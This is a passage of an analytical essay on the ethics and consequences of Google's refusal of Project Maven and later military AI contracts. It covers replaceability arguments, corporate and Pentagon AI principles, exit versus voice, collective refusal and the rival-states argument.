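Parfit's example of a rescue shows why it can matter morally that someone else would have done the work. Four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people elsewhere without help. The fifth should go elsewhere, because the miners will live anyway. By the same reasoning, Google deserved little blame for leaving Maven to capable rivals and putting its engineers on other useful work.

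The symmetry is exact if we judge only by results. Let *V* be the total value of Maven's vision software over some period, negative if it did more harm than good, and let *o* be the offset share. Then

effect of refusing = −(1 − *o*) × *V*

At the earlier seven-year estimate of 95% for *o*, Google's refusal prevented 5 of every 100 units of good or harm that the software would otherwise have done.

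A patriotic critic could reply that refusing is unfair even if it does no damage, because Google enjoyed the country's protection and left others to provide it. Glover thought a similar complaint about people who don't help to push a car was reasonable, because the others then have to push harder. But he saw nothing unfair in leaving a task to others when it doesn't add to their burden. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his essay, objects that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even when it doesn't burden them. The complaint against Google is weak on either view, because Microsoft and Amazon were willing to do the work and earned money from it.

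On Kutz's view, taking part in a wrong matters in itself, so "someone else would have done it" is a much better excuse for refusing to help with good work than for agreeing to help with bad work. A swimmer who stays on the beach because a lifeguard is already reaching a drowning child has done nothing wrong, but a man who pushes a child into the water because someone else was about to do it has, even though in each case the result would have been the same without him. The view therefore favours refusal when a company is unsure whether the work it has been offered is good or bad.

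### What each view implies for Google

The table returns to the assumption that Maven did more harm than good, and gives each view's verdict on renewing the contract in 2018.

| View | Full replacement | Partial replacement | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the act's own effects count (Glover, Kagan) | Permissible, unless side effects or a real chance of stopping Maven count against it | Wrong if the harm from the extra months outweighs the benefits | Wrong |
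| Acts that harm together (Parfit in 1984) | Wrong if Google belongs to a group that causes the harm | Wrong on the same ground, and for Google's own effect | Wrong because of Google's own effect |
| Integrity (Williams) | Engineers who object may refuse | The same | The same, with a stronger case for the company to refuse |
| Intentional participation (Kutz) | Google shares accountability | The same | The same |
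| Degrees of complicity (Lepora and Goodin) | Some blame, reduced by low centrality | More blame | Most blame |

Someone who argues "better us than them" would reverse some of these verdicts, but only if the rival would have done more harm. The argument doesn't apply if no one else would have done the work.

Google's case falls in the middle column, close to full replacement. Judged by results alone, renewing would have been only a small wrong if Maven was harmful, as would refusing if Maven was good. The case of the two gunmen is a good reason to reject premise 1, so replaceability could not have excused Google for doing work it believed to be wrong. But a company that refuses in order to avoid taking part in a wrong needs a reason to think the work is wrong, and in 2018 Google's employees had far less evidence about that than about who would replace them.

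## What a refusal can change besides capability

Google's refusal probably delayed the Pentagon's work on its drone-video models by a few months. But a refusal can have longer-lasting effects if it changes the rules a company sets for itself, the rules a government adopts, or the terms other companies accept. Some of these effects may be harmful, for example if the work goes to a company that asks fewer questions, or if the government punishes the next company that objects.

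### Google's rules for itself

In April 2018 Diane Greene told a staff meeting that Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had ethical principles in place. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without them, according to Fortune (2018). Google published its AI principles that June and promised not to build four kinds of AI. The first two were weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The other two, AI likely to do overall harm and AI whose purpose conflicts with international law or human rights, were too general to decide most contracts. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

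These rules might not have excluded Maven. Google had called its work non-offensive, and Lieutenant General Shanahan, Maven's former director, still said in late 2019 that "it is not a weapons project". If the main purpose of labelling drone video is to save analysts time, Google could have renewed the contract without breaking the rules. Google also said it would consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", so it could be readier to sell the military something that other companies also sold.

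Some evidence suggests the principles affected later decisions. In Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019), Kent Walker said Google reviewed a project to teach computers to read lips until the company was confident nobody could use the technology for long-range surveillance. But he also described the Maven decision as a "reset" about one contract, and said Google was working with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center on cybersecurity, health care and business automation.

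The largest contract that Google turned down while citing its AI principles was JEDI, a single cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google dropped out in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit those principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract, according to ITPro's *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project*. Girl Geek X's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud competition* reports that the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, credited "sustained" pressure from workers.

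Poulson doubted Google's ethical reason for not bidding. Google lacked the certifications and was almost certain to lose to Amazon or Microsoft, so he thought it mainly wanted to avoid an embarrassing defeat. Google also said it would have bid if the Pentagon had split the contract among several companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

Later events offer a rough test of these explanations. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and planned to approach Google about its replacement (Fortune, 2021). In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the $9 billion replacement contract. Copp and O'Brien (2022) wrote in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* that the new cloud would hold secret and top-secret data and serve as a backbone for the Pentagon's "modern war operations". Google's weapons pledge was still in force, so if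 it had kept Google out of JEDI, it should have been an obstacle to this contract too.

Splitting the contract between companies might have made an ethical difference, because Google could have declined one task without giving up the rest, and the Pentagon could have run a weapons programme on another company's servers. But the business explanation needs fewer assumptions, so JEDI is weak evidence that Google lost anything because of its principles.

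### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone. Two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune (2025). In Defense One's *What Google's return to defense AI means* (2025), a person familiar with the decision said that the business had changed completely since 2018 and that it was time to "turn the page on Maven".

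A year later Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It dropped out on 11 February 2026, although its proposal was among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google could therefore still turn down military work on ethical grounds without the pledge, but the pledge would probably have stopped it from entering.

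On 27 April Google signed the agreement that let the military use Gemini on classified networks. It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and might have made concessions elsewhere.

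In eight years, Google went from refusing work that Microsoft and Amazon accepted to accepting terms that look looser than OpenAI's. Its principles probably kept it out of some weapons work during that time, but they did not bind the company once its managers wanted the business, because Google had written the rules itself and could delete them.

### The Pentagon's AI ethics principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI, drafted by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

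The timing suggests that the Google revolt had some influence. Work on the principles began in July 2018 on the orders of Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, according to ExecutiveGov (2018). That was a month after Google's announcement and days after the internal memo warning that the department was losing the argument over military AI. The Center for Public Integrity described this work as one of two attempts to win over AI engineers. The other was the Joint AI Center, which was to start with disaster relief.

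Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, said the demand for principles had come from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. But Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), which quotes him, calls the effort "in part" a response to Maven, and Marcuse hoped that published principles would reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. Both explanations could be true, since Deasy may have wanted principles because the department had just lost Google.

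Heather Roff, the principles' primary author, emphasised other aims. In the Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), she says she was trying to work out what was really new about AI for a department that had used it since the late 1970s. She also hoped for a "norm cascade", in which allies would adopt similar rules. The board gave its reasons in a supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, including competition with authoritarian states and the need to rebuild ties with universities and companies after what it saw as thirty years of weakening. The document also cites a law for the 2019 budget year that directed the Pentagon to develop ethical policies for AI.

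The Pentagon would therefore probably have written some AI ethics policy without the revolt. The revolt more likely affected when the Pentagon started that work and how openly it did it. Marcuse said the board was looking for critics of military AI, and the board held public hearings at universities. The best evidence of a change in attitude is a 2019 interview with Shanahan, excerpted by the blog Ethical Psychology. He was planning to hire an ethicist for the Joint AI Center, and he said that "we would not have thought about this a year ago".

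It is harder to show that the principles changed what the military did. PBS reported that Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because people can interpret a phrase like "appropriate levels of judgment" in many ways. Marcuse had talked in 2018 about deciding "what we won't do", but none of the five principles bans a particular use of AI, and Maven could continue under all of them.

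The principles had some practical effects. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit turned them into questions for its contractors, such as whether they had assessed possible harms and could return to an earlier version if a system failed. By January 2022 the unit had used these questions on several programmes. At the Brookings event, a British defence official said to expect "very significant alignment" between his country's forthcoming principles and those of the United States and NATO. So at least part of Roff's norm cascade happened, and Google's employees may deserve a little of the credit.

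The revolt may also have affected weapons policy directly. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Trump administration had been discussing whether to make clear to weapons engineers that existing policy did not ban autonomy. The dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least temporarily.

### Whether other companies followed

In April 2018 Schmidt told Congress that the leading technology companies would probably reach "some kind of consensus" on acceptable military uses of AI, according to The Verge. Google's refusal could have helped shape that consensus. If one respected company rules out a kind of work, engineers elsewhere can ask why their employer still does it, and rivals may decide that the contract isn't worth the trouble.

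That did not happen with Maven, since Microsoft and Amazon took over much of the work. By May 2026 the companies had reached something like a consensus, but it was the opposite of what Google's protesters had wanted. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, and that only Anthropic had refused. Google's managers could now cite their rivals in defence of the deal. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a company statement that Google was "proud to be part of a broad consortium". A standard can spread in either direction, and each company that accepts "any lawful use" makes it easier for the next to accept it.

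Google's employees were also in a weaker position than in 2018. About 1,000 signed an open letter against the new agreement, compared with more than 4,000 against Maven. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise. Some staff didn't know about the agreement because managers had never announced it. Manson told Hendrix that other companies reduced the conflict by letting people who objected to government work move to another department. That respects individual consciences, but it also means the people most likely to object to a project's next stage are no longer working on it.

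Anthropic's refusal provides better evidence of influence on rivals. After OpenAI took the Pentagon's offer, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Critics had an obvious comparison because OpenAI had signed what Anthropic would not. But Google signed two months later, apparently on looser terms, and attracted much less criticism. A refusal can therefore put pressure on the company that takes the work instead, but perhaps only while the public is paying attention.

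### Leaving or staying to argue

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways of responding to an organisation's failings. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things. Exit does not always put pressure on the organisation. In one of Hirschman's examples, dissatisfied customers of Nigeria's state railway switched to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers hardly noticed the lost income, and they no longer had to deal with the customers who would have complained most effectively.

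Like the railway, the Pentagon had money and other suppliers. Google's employees cared a great deal about how the military would use their work, and when Google left, the Pentagon replaced it with contractors whose employees protested less.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two strategies in a mathematical model in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). A company in the model can produce cleanly or in a dirty way that harms outsiders. Its investors spread their money over many companies, and some give a little weight to other people's welfare. Investors can sell their shares or keep them and vote, and the majority's decision binds the company. Customers can also boycott it.

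Voting works well in this model because a vote matters only when it is decisive. Suppose that switching to the clean method costs a company $50 million and spares outsiders $100 million of harm, a net gain of $50 million. An investor with a thousandth of the shares would lose $50,000. If she values other people's welfare at only 1% of her own, the gain is worth about $500,000 to her, so she votes for the clean method. Voting therefore produces the best outcome for society when most investors care even slightly about other people. Selling produces that outcome only if almost everyone cares a good deal, because otherwise less scrupulous investors buy the shares. If most investors are entirely selfish, they outvote the rest, and exit works better than voice, though neither usually produces the best outcome.

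This is a strong result, but it depends on having a vote. Google had no vote at the Pentagon, and its employees had none at Google. Ordinary shareholders could not have forced a change either, because the founders control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A contractor can only bargain, and its voice is strongest when the customer fears losing it. Hirschman similarly argued that the threat of exit makes voice more effective. Google's employees won in 2018 partly because the company feared that more of them would leave.

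Google could still have shaped parts of Maven by staying. It could have pressed for more openness. Shanahan said the government had been willing to discuss Maven publicly and that Google's reluctance to do so was part of the problem. Google's engineers were working on the interface, where small choices matter, such as how the software marks a person on screen. They could also have insisted on better testing before the models reached the field. All of this would have affected how well Maven worked, but Google would have had much less say over whom the military decided to strike, which was its employees' main worry.

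MeriTalk reported that Marcuse urged engineers to stay and influence military AI from inside. But people who stay can lose their influence without noticing. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the Johnson administration, where their colleagues tolerated their dissent but could discount it because it was predictable. The Google researcher Alex Turner spent two months trying to stop the 2026 agreement from inside the company and failed.

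Google still had some influence after leaving Maven. Schmidt continued to chair the board that wrote the Pentagon's principles, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* notes that its members included a Google executive. In 2020 Google hired Marcuse for its government business, according to GovCon Wire's *Former DIB Exec Director Joshua Marcuse to Join Google’s Public Sector Business*. The refusal seems to have made the Pentagon more interested in what technologists thought, so leaving may have given them more influence over general rules while removing any say over Maven's details.

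### Refusing together

Companies that refuse together can stop work that one company's refusal would only delay, or make the buyer change its terms. But they may fail to coordinate even if they would all prefer to refuse together.

Suppose two companies can do a job. Each values stopping the work at 8. The contract is worth 10 to a company that gets all of it, or 5 to each if they share it. The table shows what one company gains.

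| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 8 | 0 |
| Company accepts | 10 | 5 |

Each company does better by accepting, whatever its rival does, so both accept and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had refused. If they valued stopping the work at 12, each would refuse as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A credible promise from rivals may therefore be enough for companies with strong objections, but companies with weaker objections need some way to punish a rival that breaks the agreement.

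Classified contracts make both harder, because a company may not find out what its rival has signed. Public promises can also fail quickly. OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's two limits, but announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

Drug makers' refusal to supply American executions went much further. By May 2016, when Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs for executions, more than 20 American and European companies had done the same, and states could no longer buy the drugs on the open market, The New York Times reported. Some states postponed executions, but others bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, or turned to other methods. This nearly industry-wide refusal did not end executions, but it disrupted them far more than one company could have.

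American competition law makes an explicit agreement between AI companies risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that low bids would endanger public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city government raised their fees. AI companies would be asking for limits on use, not more money, which might help them. In 1982 the Court protected a civil-rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi as political expression. But those boycotters were not competitors bargaining with a customer, so AI companies could not count on the same protection.

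Companies have safer options. Each can decide independently to refuse and can publish its limits. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that would bind every supplier, removing the advantage of accepting work that others refuse. In April 2026, though, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI.

### The price of refusing

If the government may punish a refusal, the company has to consider more than the contract. Let *L* be the value of the contract, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* what the penalty would cost. Then

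expected cost of refusing = *L* + *p* × *F*

If a contract is worth $200 million and refusing it carries a 50% chance of losing $2 billion in other business, refusing costs $1.2 billion on average, six times the contract's value. These sums are similar in scale to those Anthropic had at stake, whereas Google faced no known penalty in 2018.

A government that punishes one company may therefore get others to accept its terms without threatening them. Nolan writes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing the Pentagon's terms, as we would expect if the penalties against Anthropic had deterred it. But the evidence for deterrence is weak, because Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished anyone and had commercial reasons to sign. The courts have also disagreed about the penalties, so the next company can't be sure what it risks.

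Penalties might also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. A company that can't safely decline later work may turn down its first military contract, especially if most of its income comes from customers who don't care about defence. Officials can reasonably refuse to buy a product whose terms they dislike, but punishing the company as well makes selling to them riskier for every supplier.

The government can also punish one company more easily than several. It could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace it. If all four had refused, excluding them would have left the military without a leading American model. Refusing together therefore protects companies from retaliation and makes their refusal more effective, but punishing the first company to refuse makes others less likely to join it.

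### The rival-states argument

Many officials and executives argue that refusals at home help America's rivals. Officials pointed out to the Center for Public Integrity that China can conscript experts, while American companies can turn down military work. If AI helps to decide wars, the argument goes, each refusal weakens the United States relative to China. In November 2018 General Joe Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had a hard time with companies that shared intellectual property in China but then did not want to work for the American military.

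The hypocrisy charge had some basis. Google had experimented with a censored search engine for China, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that December that it had no plans to launch one. Walker later said that Google limited its work in China to advertising and open-source research. Poulson replied that the complaint was selective, because officials seldom criticised Microsoft, a large Pentagon contractor, for censoring search results there. He may be right about the officials' motives, but their criticism of Google's work in China could still be correct.

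The main argument depends on how much capability a refusal removes. If other American companies made up for Google's exit within about four months, China gained at most four months on one kind of software. That gain would matter only if software for watching groups such as ISIS from drones was useful in a contest between the United States and China.

The purpose of the refused work matters too. A ban on the mass surveillance of Americans doesn't reduce the military's ability to fight China, but a ban on autonomous weapons might if those weapons work reliably and react faster than people can. Amodei doubted their reliability, and an unreliable weapon could hurt the side that uses it.

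Another reply is that the argument helps create the race it describes. If each country builds military AI faster because the other is doing so, both may end up with less-tested weapons and no advantage. The two governments are in a similar position to the companies in the table, and would need an agreement that each could verify. A single company's refusal doesn't create such an agreement, so this reply supports negotiations between governments more than it supports Google's decision.

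Shanahan thought the United States should be proud of its ethics process, and said that China and Russia had not held public hearings on military AI and never would. Marcuse saw a practical advantage in this, because a country that cannot conscript its engineers has to persuade them. Some will be more willing to do military work if they know they can refuse the next project. But some will also use that freedom to refuse work the country needs. The loss would be greatest where only one or two companies could do the work, and the rival-states argument would be much stronger there than it was against Google.
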